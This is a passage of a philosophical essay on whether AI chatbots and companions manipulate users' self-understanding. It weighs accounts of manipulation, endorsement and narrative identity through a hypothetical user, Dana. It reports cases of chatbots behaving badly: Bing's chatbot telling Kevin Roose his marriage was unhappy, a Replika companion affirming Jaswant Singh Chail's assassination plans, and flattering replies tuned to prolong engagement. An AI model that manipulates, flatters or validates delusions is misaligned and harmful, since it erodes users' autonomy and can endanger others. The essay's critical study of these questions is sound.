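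Their best-known example is an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. When the journalist Kevin Roose mentioned a lovely Valentine's dinner with his wife, the chatbot bluntly tried to change his account of his own marriage, telling him that the dinner had been boring and that he wasn't happily married, because he wasn't with the chatbot. Microsoft had little to gain from a search assistant that courted its users, and it limited the length of conversations within days. On Klenk's account, the company wasn't manipulating Roose, since it didn't aim to change his mind about his wife. Judging the product by its maker's aims would therefore have missed the problem.

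Companions also have no natural ending. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realised that the companion's existence depended on their conversations, and felt unable to face it for a day. They suggest that designers could let companions become more independent or bring their stories to a close. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and moved out. A company that charges a monthly subscription has little reason to build in an ending like this.

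### When the provider changes the partner

A provider's power over a chatbot can matter even when the provider's aims are harmless. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. In 2017 Robert Clowes imagined Otto keeping his notes in an app instead. As Osler retells the story, "Cloud-Otto" uses the app to remember his favourite places in New York. Then an upgrade introduces a subscription without his knowledge. The free version no longer keeps personal places and recommends popular tourist spots instead.

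When Otto asks the app where he likes to go, it lists tourist spots, and he goes to them. Nobody has argued with him or flattered him. He can't tell from memory that the list is wrong, because he relied on the app to remember for him. After a few months the new list is accurate in a way, since he does spend his evenings in tourist restaurants.

Something similar could happen to Dana. Suppose her provider cuts costs by keeping only its most recent notes about each user, and hers cover the course, the choir and the promotion. The chatbot's notes no longer include her half-marathon, only things that went wrong. They make her look like a quitter, though nobody at the company intended that. She is better off than Otto because she remembers the race and has friends who watched her finish. The danger from a provider's control therefore grows as a person relies more on the chatbot and has fewer other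 ways to check what it says.

Some political philosophers, notably Philip Pettit, hold that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. For example, a servant is unfree even if the master is kind. On this view, Dana has a complaint if one company can rewrite the chatbot that helps her interpret her life. The complaint is weaker if she can read and correct the notes, take them elsewhere or stop using the product.

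In 2023, the company behind Replika used this power to remove the app's erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues mention that users' reactions resembled grief. The company later restored the feature for existing users, which pleased many of them but also confirmed that the company controlled it. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, calls such reactions "update blues" and introduces them with a woman whose old friend, a chatbot, became forgetful and shallow until someone fixed it. Users made similar complaints when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in its main interface. Knox and colleagues add an older case from Japan, where owners of Sony's robot dogs held mourning ceremonies after the company stopped repairing the dogs.

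A loss of this kind can damage a self-narrative. Someone who thinks of a companion as the one who stood by her after she lost her job may wonder, once it turns cold, whether that part of her life was what she thought it was. But causing grief is different from manipulating people. A company may have good reasons to remove sexual content, and customers also mourn a café that closes. What control mostly gives providers is a set of duties, such as warning users before a major change and letting them keep their records. Knox and colleagues suggest going further, with insurance to keep servers running or contracts that oblige a failing company to publish its code. (Some laws already impose duties on companion apps, and the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger has a wider analysis of such companions.)

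### Friends and publishers have motives too

If mixed motives ruled out good help, Dana could hardly get any. Her brother wants her to stay in town, her therapist charges by the hour, and the publisher of a self-help book wants her to buy the sequel.

A profit motive is compatible with Klenk's account, which concerns how someone chose a method and not whether they profit from it. A therapist who needs the income can still ask a question because the answer will help Dana understand something. A chatbot company may likewise find that good advice makes people renew their subscriptions. Its motives to help and to profit conflict when an honest reply would end the conversation and a flattering one would prolong it. The replies it rewards in those cases are better evidence of its priorities than its mission statement is.

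Chatbot providers can also change what their product says to Dana while she is using it, and test wordings on 10,000 users to find the one that keeps them engaged longest. A publisher can't do this with a book. Her brother can put pressure on her, but he can only do this to people he knows, and Dana has had thirty years to learn when to ignore him. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should be held to stricter standards on deception and manipulation than people ordinarily are. Providers' greater reach and ability to adjust their products are a good reason to agree, at least for products they tune on their users' behaviour.

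Another reply is that critics exaggerate how attached people are. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. In psychology, being attached to someone means wanting to stay close to them, turning to them in distress, drawing confidence from them to explore the world, and suffering when separated from them. Behavioural addiction requires more than heavy use, such as losing control of the habit or continuing despite real harm. The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction.

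This is a good reason to avoid calling every devoted Replika user an addict. Strong attachment may still occur, since 12 studies are few and the reviewers don't claim to have found them all. The argument from control also doesn't depend on attachment. Otto relies on his app without loving it, and the participants who stayed to hear "one more thing" had known Jessie for as little as five minutes.

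### Dana's replies and their senders

If C's product sent reply B word for word, it would be manipulative on Klenk's account, because its purpose would be to keep Dana typing. The same reply from a provider that had seriously tried to make its model give people relevant evidence would be bad but not manipulative. Many real providers fall between these two. Dana might well give "free spirit" a thumbs-up, but her click would show that the sentence pleased her, not that it gave her any reason to believe it. A provider that knows this and trains on such clicks anyway is careless in Klenk's sense, even if it doesn't care how long she stays.

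Reply C would still be manipulative if a charity had sent it to console her. Klenk points out that people with benign goals can use manipulative means. So the provider's aim can count against an innocent-looking reply, but it can't excuse C's wording.

Reply A is the hardest case for this view, because questions keep people typing too. If C's provider found that asking users what they had finished led to longer chats, its system would start sending A for the same reason it now sends C. On the carelessness account, the provider would be acting manipulatively. Yet Dana would read the same useful questions, remember her half-marathon and reach a sounder conclusion, so it seems odd to say she was manipulated. Klenk's account allows for this, because it defines only acting manipulatively, not being manipulated.

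The provider's aim therefore matters less for tonight's reply than for later ones. If a system sends Dana good questions because they prolong the conversation, it will stop sending them when something else prolongs it more.

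## The view that the person's own considered endorsement decides

Judging the chatbot's influence by the wording of a reply or the provider's aims leaves out what Dana herself thinks of the result. Suppose a year from now she still calls herself a free spirit, remembers where she got the phrase, and is glad of it. Many people would say the description has become hers, and that outsiders who insist a chatbot manipulated her are being condescending. Philosophers call it endorsement when a person, on reflection, approves of a belief, value or self-description and of how she came by it.

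An account based on endorsement leaves it to Dana to decide whether free spirits live better than office managers. The difficulty is saying what her approval must be like to settle the question.

### Wanting to want something

In the 1970s Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin tried to work out which decisions deserve protection from people who want to interfere for someone's own good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, they settled on decisions rooted in what the person values, which they explained using levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is about another desire, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. On Frankfurt's account, people act autonomously if they act on a desire they want to be moved by.

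Frankfurt's best-known examples are about addiction. An unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing she would act on a different desire. Pomona College lecture notes on Frankfurt's 1971 paper contrast this addict with the "wanton", who has cravings but no view about which of them to act on. Neither has a free will in Frankfurt's sense. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), on a strict version of the account, an addict who has no objection to her addiction governs herself even if she couldn't resist the drug.

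This view has more trouble with "I'm a free spirit" than with a craving, because "I'm a free spirit" is partly a belief. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* objects that higher-level approval doesn't explain what makes a belief someone's own. Wanting to be moved by her wish to travel helps make that wish Dana's own, but wanting to believe that she is a free spirit gives her a reason to double-check the belief. Her endorsement can settle whether she takes on the description as a way to live, but not whether it fits what she has done so far.

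"Identifying with" a trait is also ambiguous, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) treats as one of the main objections to the account. Dana might identify with giving up easily only in the sense that she acknowledges it, as people acknowledge a bad knee. This sense is too weak, because people acknowledge their addictions too. If identifying with the trait means approving of it, the requirement is too strong, because people have plenty of traits they would rather not have that are still thoroughly their own. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that theories of autonomy need two separate forms of endorsement to make sense of such people.

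Dworkin also saw that approval can have the wrong causes. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he adds that the process by which a person comes to identify with her motives must itself meet certain constraints. Nothing may influence that process in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). This condition is plausible, but it leaves open which influences make the process alien.

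### Christman's test

John Christman's original 1991 account, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), also considers the person's past. On this account, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her lack of resistance must not come from something that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational.

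In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman replaced resistance with alienation. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets out the conditions, which apply to the basic values and commitments that organise a person's life. A self-description can play that role if someone is about to resign because of it. As steps, the test runs roughly like this:

1. Check that she is able to form intentions based on the description and act on them.
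2. Check that she is generally able to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. Imagine that she reflects on it at length, in a variety of conditions, with an adequate account of how she came to have it.
4. Ask whether she would then be alienated from it, meaning that she would feel and judge that it had no place in an acceptable story of her life, given her lasting sense of who she is.
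5. Make sure that nothing distorts the reflection imagined in steps 3 and 4.

Suppose Dana has adopted reply B's phrase and is drafting a letter of resignation. She can act on the phrase and think critically about herself. Step 3 means imagining her on a good day at work as well as on a bad night. She would also have to know that she had just missed a promotion when she typed four words, that the chatbot answered with a flattering verdict, and that she then stopped wondering why someone else had got the job.

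At step 4, Dana might say that she nearly left her job over what amounted to a horoscope, in which case the description isn't hers. It is hers if she says instead that the chatbot was guessing, but that the guess made her notice how much happier she is when she plans her own day, and that she means to keep the description. She needn't be wholehearted about it, since Christman describes alienation as feeling constrained by a trait and "wanting decidedly to repudiate it". Step 5 rules out reflection that Dana does when she is exhausted, or while the chatbot is still reassuring her.

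Quante doubts that this improves on asking for approval. If only deep alienation counts, nearly everything short of a collapse in the person's sense of herself passes the test. If milder discomfort counts too, the test is about as demanding as the wholehearted approval that Christman wanted to avoid. Most people are somewhere between alienation and wholehearted approval, a little embarrassed by how they describe themselves. Quante would rather treat people as autonomous until someone has grounds for a challenge. That seems a sensible way to treat Dana, and a verdict on her character drawn from four words is good grounds for a challenge.

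A more practical worry is how much Dana would need to know. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman discusses the objection that such reflection assumes more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. With a chatbot, Dana would also need to know the history of reply B, including the instructions, notes and reward signals behind it, most of which she can't see.

Because Dana's reflection is hypothetical, someone else can judge what she would conclude. That could be the chatbot's provider, for whom it is convenient to believe that she would approve. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) considers models that serve people's reflective preferences, roughly what they would want after thinking it over. It warns that this could become a more insidious kind of manipulation, in which a model steers people away from what they want now because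 it predicts, perhaps from sparse data, that they will benefit in the long run.

### Ann and Beth

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes a case in which a person fully approves of her life on reflection, yet something still seems badly wrong. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, and when persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much, and when she reflects on her new way of life, she approves of it, as Ann does.

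In one thought experiment, Ann and Beth have matching minds, but Beth's devotion to work seems less her own than Ann's. Because their minds match, nothing about Beth's present state can explain the difference. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, uses such "psychological twins" to argue that an account of autonomy has to look at how people came to have their values.

Frankfurt accepted the opposite conclusion. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as saying that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as moral responsibility goes. After all, nobody, including Ann, chooses the circumstances that form them. But this is a claim about responsibility, and Dana could be fully responsible for resigning and still have a complaint against whoever talked her into it.

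Christman's test seems to handle this case better, because it requires Beth to learn what the dean did. Weimer thinks it still has trouble, because Beth's reaction would depend on her current values, which the brainwashers chose. She may be outraged, or she may say it was the best thing anyone ever did for her. Weimer points out that implanted values can become the starting point of a person's self-evaluation, so she judges everything else about herself by them and seldom questions them.

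Mele's own solution, roughly, is that a value isn't authentically someone's own if she got it in a way that bypassed her control over her mental life and, as a result, she is practically unable to shed it. This applies to Beth, but it wouldn't apply to someone who reads reply B, likes it and could drop it tomorrow.

A more recent case of Mele's is closer to Dana's because it involves a person's view of himself. Phil helps his neighbours and gives to charity, but has philosophical reasons for thinking that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons implant the belief that he does deserve them. The next morning he helps to build a house, as he often does, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects few readers to feel that Phil isn't responsible for his good deed. The surgeons changed one of Phil's opinions about himself but left his kindness alone, whereas the dean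 replaced the values that Beth would have used to object. After a single reply, Dana is much more like Phil, because she can still draw on the rest of her character to argue against the phrase.

A person could also lose control of a desire or self-image that she chose freely. Weimer retells Mele's story of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to make herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later judges that it is too dangerous and wants to stop, but can't. She chose her desire freely but no longer controls it. In a milder case, someone might tell her AI companion to call her fearless every morning, come to think that this is making her reckless, and find that she can't think of herself in any other way. Her inability to get out of the practice now matters as well as her original choice.

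These cases rest on readers' intuitions, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Manipulated Agents*, a review of a later book by Mele, raises a general problem with basing definitions on them. Philosophers who share the intuition about brainwashing also disagree about its source. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes one camp that blames the victim's lack of ultimate control over her actions and another that blames damage to her psychological capacities. The first explanation would make Ann unfree as well, and the second doesn't obviously apply to Beth, who can reason well.

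### The circularity problem

Something like Beth's situation can arise without brainwashers. Suppose that in the weeks after reply B the chatbot also tells Dana that a true description of herself will feel like a relief, and that people who keep asking for evidence are still living by office rules. One evening Dana wonders whether she really is a free spirit. She applies the chatbot's test and finds that the phrase does feel like a relief.

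The problem for the endorsement view is this:

1. The view treats a self-description as Dana's own if she approves of it on reflection.
2. To reflect on it, she needs standards for judging self-descriptions.
3. The conversation that supplied the description may also have supplied those standards.
4. If so, her approval shows only that two products of the same conversation fit each other.

Dana could ask whether she approves of the standards, but she would need further standards for that, and the same question arises about them. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that moving to higher levels cannot guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced the higher-level desires too. Frankfurt held that the regress ends when someone commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to go on deliberating. A confident verdict readily brings people to that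 point, so the chatbot may have caused Dana's lack of reservations.

Borrowing standards is not a problem in itself. Dana got hers from parents, teachers, novels and a swimming coach, and someone with no borrowed standards couldn't reflect on anything. It becomes a problem when a single source supplies both the description and the standard for checking it, and displaces other standards that might have counted against the description. Before the chat, Dana would have checked the description by asking what she had actually finished.

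Hyun's remedy is to require that a person's values have a history free of coercion and manipulation. This may be fine in a theory of autonomy, but using endorsement to explain what manipulation is would then be circular. Christman's fifth step raises a similar difficulty. It needs a list of things that distort reflection, such as false information, exhaustion or pressure, and anyone who draws up that list must again ask how influence bypasses a person's reasoning.

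### Delay, outside information and other people

The best replies to the circularity problem try to bring in something that the conversation didn't supply.

Delay is the cheapest. Dana could leave the resignation letter in a drawer for a month. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that systems built to hold attention work on momentary desires, and that people's ownership of their views can't consist in a stream of those. A month gives momentary desires time to pass. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* similarly suggests follow-up surveys on whether users feel they are achieving their reflective goals. (How much later regret or satisfaction reveals is partly a question for experiments.)

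But a delay is more likely to change a person's mood than the standards she judges by. Beth would still approve after ten years. Dana will probably keep talking to the chatbot during the month, and the same paper points out that a model may influence the preferences that determine its reward. Good survey results could then mean that the users had changed to suit the model. If Dana resigns in the first week, she will also have a strong motive to conclude that she was right.

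Independent information does better on matters of fact. Her manager might tell her that the successful candidate had a qualification she lacks, which has nothing to do with giving up or with free spirits. But she still has to interpret that answer, and if she has accepted that only office people need evidence, she will take her manager's explanation as another example of how office people think.

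Other people can challenge that standard as well as the facts. A friend who ran the half-marathon with Dana might tell her that she looked stubborn at kilometre eighteen, not like a free spirit, and that stubbornness is the best thing about her. Dana would then have a different idea of what matters in a life, from someone who was there. But friends can be wrong, and some people have spent years among relatives who told them they were useless. For them a chatbot may be the first source of a kinder standard, and it would be perverse to make them check it with the family, because the family's standard isn't truer just for being older.

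If Dana still accepts her new description after a month, and after hearing her manager's explanation and her friend's teasing, it is hard to attribute that to one flattering reply. People have about as much assurance as this, at most, about their own values. This test doesn't help with Beth, because she would interpret the passing months, the facts and her friends' remarks by the standards the dean paid to have instilled in her.

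### Finding a self or making one

Which standards count as Dana's own depends partly on what a self is. Dworkin called a person's higher-order preferences her "true self". The idea that each person has her own nature to express goes back to the Romantics. John Stuart Mill wrote that someone whose desires don't express his own nature has no more character than a steam engine. Jean-Paul Sartre held that people have no such nature in advance and make themselves through their choices.

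These pictures lead to different complaints about manipulation. If Dana has a true self to find, a manipulator gives her a distorted account of it that she comes to believe, so what matters most is whether reply B is accurate. If she makes herself, a manipulator interferes by hiding options or by closing a question that she was still working on. Reply B could then wrong her even if it suited her perfectly, because it presents her character as settled before she has finished deciding what it will be.

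The two pictures also differ over hopeful statements. If Dana tells the chatbot "I'm someone who finishes things", a believer in true selves will ask whether that is true. On Sartre's picture it may be a resolution, and in that case a chatbot that replied by listing her abandoned projects would have misunderstood her.

*AI-Mediated Self* describes research in which adolescents' college application essays were less personally meaningful and less representative of their authentic selves when they used language models than when they wrote on their own. The students nonetheless saw the AI essays as better, and felt less confident in their own abilities. Someone who believes in a true self will say that the AI essays misdescribed the students, and someone who thinks people make themselves will add that the students missed a chance to do some of that by writing their own essays.

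Neither picture is satisfactory by itself. Nobody has a reliable way of finding the true self, so if a company claimed that its model had found yours, nobody could check. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman also objected that Dworkin and Frankfurt assume that a self nothing has shaped sits at the top of the hierarchy. But people can't make themselves from nothing either. Dana did run that half-marathon, and she needs some values before she can choose others, which again raises the question of where the first ones came from. It seems more reasonable to say that she makes a life story out of material she didn't choose. Marya Schechtman has proposed constraints on such stories. On this view, a chatbot can go wrong by misrepresenting the material or by making the story for her.

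### Changes that nobody could have foreseen

People sometimes change in ways that their earlier selves wouldn't have approved of or understood, and are glad they did. The philosopher L. A. Paul's standard example is becoming a parent, which people can't fully imagine beforehand and which changes what they care about. Agnes Callard writes about people who set out to acquire a value they only partly understand, such as someone who takes a music class hoping to learn to love music that now bores her.

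If only the values Dana held before she met the chatbot could justify a change in her values, no change would be legitimate. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes in people's values but also avoid preventing legitimate ones. A chatbot that kept steering Dana back to what she cared about last year wouldn't be neutral, because it would favor her old values over any new ones.

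Judging the change by Beth's new values is no better, since she passes that test. It makes more sense to look at how the change came about. Suppose Dana starts reading poetry with the chatbot because she is bored, and a year later poetry matters more to her than any promotion. The earlier Dana would have laughed at this. But at each stage she had a reason to continue that made sense to her then, such as a poem she liked, and she could have stopped. Beth had no reasons along the way and no chance to stop.

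A change like Dana's can be authentic even though she couldn't have foreseen it, but only if she could have turned back and found out enough about what the chatbot was doing to know whether she wanted to. A gradual change isn't necessarily authentic, because manipulation can also proceed in small steps.

### What Dana would have to approve of

Reply A does well on this view because it starts the kind of reflection that endorsement requires. It still has the circularity problem, because the chatbot gives Dana a standard when it asks for evidence on both sides. But she can apply that standard to the chatbot too, by asking what evidence it has for anything it tells her. "It will feel like a relief" gives her no such way to catch a mistake. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* takes philosophy as the model for changing people's views while leaving the views their own, and reply A is a small example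 of this.

Reply C does badly because it discourages Dana from consulting her colleagues, who could supply independent standards, so her later approval counts for less. The commercial tuning matters only if she would disown the phrase "free spirit" on learning why the provider had tuned the chatbot, in which case the phrase isn't hers. The same test applies to reply B if it came from C's product.

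Dana might also keep the phrase and resent how she got it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who endorse a desire but not the way someone forced it on them, as a difficulty for historical theories like Christman's early one. This is less of a difficulty if endorsing a desire and endorsing its origin are separate judgements. Dana can reasonably say that the description is now her own and that the provider was wrong to push it on her, just as people can be grateful for a marriage that began with a lie and still object to the lie.

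The remaining case is reply B from an ordinary provider, which this view doesn't settle on the night. One person could keep the sentence for life, while another who received the same sentence would be mortified to learn how little evidence there was for it. The provider can't tell which person is which, but it can make the sentence easier to reject, for instance by admitting that it is a guess.

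## The view that a self-narrative is made with others and needs honest partners

The friend who remembers Dana looking stubborn at kilometre eighteen gives her another version of the story, which a month of waiting can't do. Some philosophers think everyone depends on others like this while composing a self-narrative, not only to check it afterwards. In their view, other people provide much of the material, suggest how the pieces fit together, and remember parts the person has forgotten. On this account, a chatbot supports Dana's self-exploration if it contributes as a good partner would, and harms her if it damages her ability to tell her own story.

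### Which stories make someone who they are

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman argued that people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as stories. Most of this understanding is implicit, so people can have it without telling anyone their story. But people can believe almost anything about themselves, so Schechtman set two conditions that a story must meet to make someone a person.

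The articulation constraint requires people to be able to explain why they act, believe and feel as they do, at least when a particular matter comes up. Schechtman describes a man who is hostile to his brother without realising it. The hostility affects his behaviour, but he can't explain it, so Schechtman counts it as less a part of his identity than the things he can explain.

The reality constraint excludes stories that rest on delusions or gross factual errors, or that a person refuses to revise when evidence contradicts them. In *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, Mackenzie and Poltera (2010) test it on the memoir of Elyn Saks, a professor of law and psychiatry who has schizophrenia. When she was ill, Saks sometimes believed that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts, but under the constraint this belief does not make her a murderer in any sense.

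Mackenzie and Poltera agree with that result but think Schechtman applies both constraints too rigidly. Saks killed nobody, but she has an illness that gives her such beliefs, and an accurate account of her life has to include that illness. For years she felt medication kept her from being her authentic self. Once she accepted the illness as part of who she was, she could see the drugs as helping her be the person she wanted to be.

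They also think the man's hostility is central to his identity whether or not he knows about it. He lacks autonomy with respect to it because he can't reflect on it, but that is a separate matter. They quote Hilde Nelson (now Hilde Lindemann), who says that identity "isn't simply a function of one's self-knowledge". If that is right, Dana's considered approval of a self-description can show that she governs herself by it, but her colleagues may still know something important about her that she has left out.

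A harder objection is that somebody has to decide what reality is. Plantikow (2008) argues in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory* that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident, overlooks that people have to interpret it, and so excludes many people with psychiatric disabilities from full personhood. For Dana, the reality constraint is more useful for checking facts than for deciding what they mean.

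### How other people hold a story together

When Saks was ill, she could not apply the reality constraint to herself, so others applied it for her. Her friends, family and colleagues had to recognise her talk of murder as a symptom rather than a confession. She wrote that her first psychoanalyst's calm presence worked "as if she were the glue that held me together". Mackenzie and Poltera use cases like this to support the general claim that people become aware of themselves as selves only through relations with others who have their own points of view.

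Lindemann makes the stronger claim that a person's identity consists partly of the stories other people tell about her. When a woman with dementia can no longer say who she is, her family can maintain her identity by continuing to treat her as the tease or the gardener she has always been. Dana's colleagues already have stories about her that her chatbot hasn't heard and that she may never have heard herself.

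### People who don't live their lives as a story

Galen Strawson thinks that not everybody is the kind of person this approach describes. In *Against Narrativity*, Strawson (2004) rejects both the claim that people experience their lives as stories and the claim that they ought to. Some people, whom he calls Diachronic, naturally feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the future. Others, whom he calls Episodic, have little or no such feeling, although they know that they are the same human being.

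Strawson is Episodic himself. He remembers falling out of a boat but has no sense that it happened to the self he is now. The past can still shape such a person, as practice shapes a musician's playing even when she doesn't recall it. Strawson worries that telling Episodic people they need a narrative will distress them needlessly and could do harm in psychotherapy. He also suspects that the more people retell their lives, the further they risk drifting from the truth. This is a serious worry for anyone who goes over the same bad week with a chatbot every night.

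Mackenzie and Poltera reply that Saks's memoir shows what it is really like to lose the connection between past, present and future. Saks felt trapped in an endless present, couldn't make sense of her experiences, and struggled to keep friends. They add that Strawson misunderstands his opponents, who don't claim that people must constantly dwell on the past. Friendship needs a shared history, even when the friends aren't reminiscing.

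This reply proves less than they want it to. Strawson keeps his promises, knows his own biography and reports no distress, so a psychotic episode is a poor model of his life. Saks's case shows that people need their experiences to hang together, which is a weaker requirement than needing a story. Schechtman's own answer to Strawson concedes more and is more convincing. To be a person, she says, someone must recognise that she continues over time and that her past actions affect her present rights and responsibilities, but she needn't feel close to her past selves. Strawson could accept most of that. (Lukić (2024) concludes that Strawson's thesis is limiting and offers no valid alternative to the narrative one.)

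Camp raises a different problem in *Stories and Selves*. Events in a story get their meaning from what they contribute to its ending, and Dana doesn't know hers. If she is running a department at fifty, the evening course will have been a blip, but if she is running a plant nursery, it may have been the first sign that she was in the wrong job. A partner who tells her now what the course meant is guessing how her life will turn out.

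A modest version of the view about partners still holds despite these objections. Most people sometimes explain themselves to someone else, whether or not they live their lives as stories, and the answers they get affect the next explanation. Strawson's objection also implies another way a partner can go wrong. If Dana is Episodic, a chatbot that turns every bad evening into a stage of her "journey" is imposing a form on her life that doesn't suit it.

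### Gaslighting, deference and railroading

Until recently, most philosophers writing about how people tell their own stories in conversation focused on partners who help. Fabry (2025), in *Narrative Gaslighting*, tries to correct this by describing partners who maliciously interfere. A gaslighter may attack a person's memory ("Are you sure this really happened?!"), her ability to make sense of what happened, or her grasp of the words she uses for it, such as "sexual harassment". If this continues long enough, she stops trusting herself to remember, interpret and name her own experiences.

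The sociologist Paige Sweet interviewed a woman, called Susan in the study, who had phoned the police after her boyfriend assaulted her. While Susan was talking to the police, he asked her with fake concern whether she was "blanking out". He attacked her memory of the assault and her ability to describe it, in front of the people who were supposed to help her. Ordinary disagreement is different. If Dana's brother says she left the choir in March, not May, he is correcting a date, and she can argue with him.

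Because Fabry describes gaslighting as malicious, a chatbot without intentions can't be a gaslighter in this sense, though a person could use one to gaslight somebody. Osler extends the idea to cases with no malicious partner. The iPhone's photo app groups pictures into short videos with sentimental music, and it may leave out pictures with angry faces. Someone who has left an abusive relationship could watch such a video and begin to doubt her memory of the relationship. A chatbot that kept telling Dana that its notes contradicted her recollections could have a similar effect.

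The philosopher Eleanor Byrne uses the term "narrative deference" for letting another person have more authority than oneself over an experience central to one's life story. One of her examples is a woman who has seizures and often dissociates beforehand. The woman relies on her partner to tell her how she behaved and to help interpret what she felt, and this affects what she reports to her psychiatrist. Her deference is sensible because he was there and she remembers little.

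Deference becomes riskier when the other person's account is sincere but partial. Byrne also describes a young man whose father assaulted him when he was small. He remembers little of it, so he asks his mother how it has affected him. She knows more than anyone, but may blame everything on his father's bad influence because of what she went through herself. People can even defer to someone they distrust if they trust themselves less, which could easily be true of Dana on the night of the promotion.

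Osler introduced the idea of narrative railroading in an earlier paper. The word comes from games, where a game master railroads players by leaving them only one way forward. In Osler's sense, people are railroaded when something narrows the range of stories they can tell about themselves and makes one much more likely than the others. This happens by degrees, and nobody escapes it completely, because every culture has a limited stock of characters and plots.

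Osler explains this process using the philosopher Peter Goldie's account of how people turn events into a story. They select some of the events, connect them, and colour them with feeling and judgement. Suppose a family often selects one child's tantrums to reminisce about and seldom her kindness. They can connect the events so that the tantrums seem to cause her mother's anxiety, or so that they seem to be a response to it. If they also make her ashamed of the outbursts, she may grow up thinking of herself as the problem child, even if her siblings only thought the stories were funny.

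Gaslighting can railroad people, because they tend to leave memories they no longer trust out of their stories. But railroading can also happen without any loss of confidence, and it is sometimes pleasant. Spotify labels its users as types of listener, such as "The Early Adopter", and a person may happily accept the label. People can resist railroading, especially if they distrust the source or the new story conflicts with others they tell about themselves.

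The view therefore covers more than manipulation. The siblings in Osler's example didn't manipulate their sister, but they made it harder for her to see herself in any other way. A chatbot could do the same to Dana even if what it said was accurate, its provider meant well and she was content.

### Chatbots as biased, trusted and obedient partners

Many people confide in chatbots because they expect not to be judged. Osler thinks this expectation is partly mistaken, because models learn from text full of prejudice about whose lives are normal. Osler cites Leidinger and Rogers, who found the most toxic stereotypes in the category of peoples and ethnicities, followed by nationalities, gender and sexual orientation. The effect on a life story could be much subtler than an insult. For example, if a woman lives alone and likes it, a chatbot might keep treating her solitude as a problem she is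 bravely working on. Osler worries that people on the margins will get less help with stories that depart from what the majority expects.

Bias does more damage if people mistake it for analysis, and they are less likely to do so when it comes from an openly prejudiced relative than from an apparently impartial chatbot. Users may defer to the chatbot as Byrne's patient defers to her partner. Her partner has a good claim to that authority because he saw the seizures, whereas the chatbot hasn't seen any of what users describe to it. Osler admits that it can't tell people about experiences they have forgotten in the way a witness can, so the authority users give it is mostly the authority to interpret.

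Osler's remaining worry is that some users have too much control over the story. In 2021 police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle, where he had gone to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a highly trained assassin, and his Replika companion, Sarai, had agreed and reassured him about his abilities. Psychiatrists later diagnosed him with psychosis. Saks also had delusions about killing, but the people around her treated them as symptoms, whereas Sarai treated Chail's as true. Most users are in no such danger, but Osler also mentions milder cases, such as a cruel person who thinks of himself as self-sacrificing, or someone who tells his life story through an extremist ideology and meets no objection.

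The two dangers need opposite remedies. A more assertive chatbot would resist the would-be assassin, but it would also give people more interpretations to defer to. One solution is for the chatbot to state facts firmly and offer interpretations tentatively. It could tell Dana plainly that "always" isn't accurate because she finished a half-marathon, then let her explain why she left the course.

### What AI companions offer and what they lack

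Replika, an AI companion, passed 40 million users in 2025. Leuenberger's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* summarises a journal article, *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026). Leuenberger starts from the fact that people learn who they are partly from how others react. For example, a man whose friends laugh at his jokes concludes that he is funny.

Leuenberger sees benefits in talking to a companion chatbot. The companion has no life of its own to talk about, so the conversation stays on the user, which encourages reflection as a diary does. People can tell it things that are embarrassing, too shocking for most listeners, or too dull to tell a friend again. Talking at length can bring out inconsistencies and self-deception. The companion's agreeable manner can also give users more confidence and a kinder picture of themselves.

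Users can also safely express a side of themselves that they hide from others, try out an idealised version of themselves, or play a completely different person, including a morally bad one, without hurting anybody. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "socio-emotional sandbox", where users try out social roles and express emotions. For someone who has never dared to contradict anyone, a week of contradicting a chatbot may be a useful start, although it won't show her how someone like her sister will react.

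The risks mostly come from the same features. Leuenberger points out that companions tend not to answer cruelty with anger or rejection, so a user who is abusive may come to think that the way he behaves is tolerable. Because a companion can't watch him at a party or ask his brother what happened, it is also badly placed to correct self-deception, and its agreeableness may strengthen the deception instead. (How much flattery actually changes people is a matter for experiments.)

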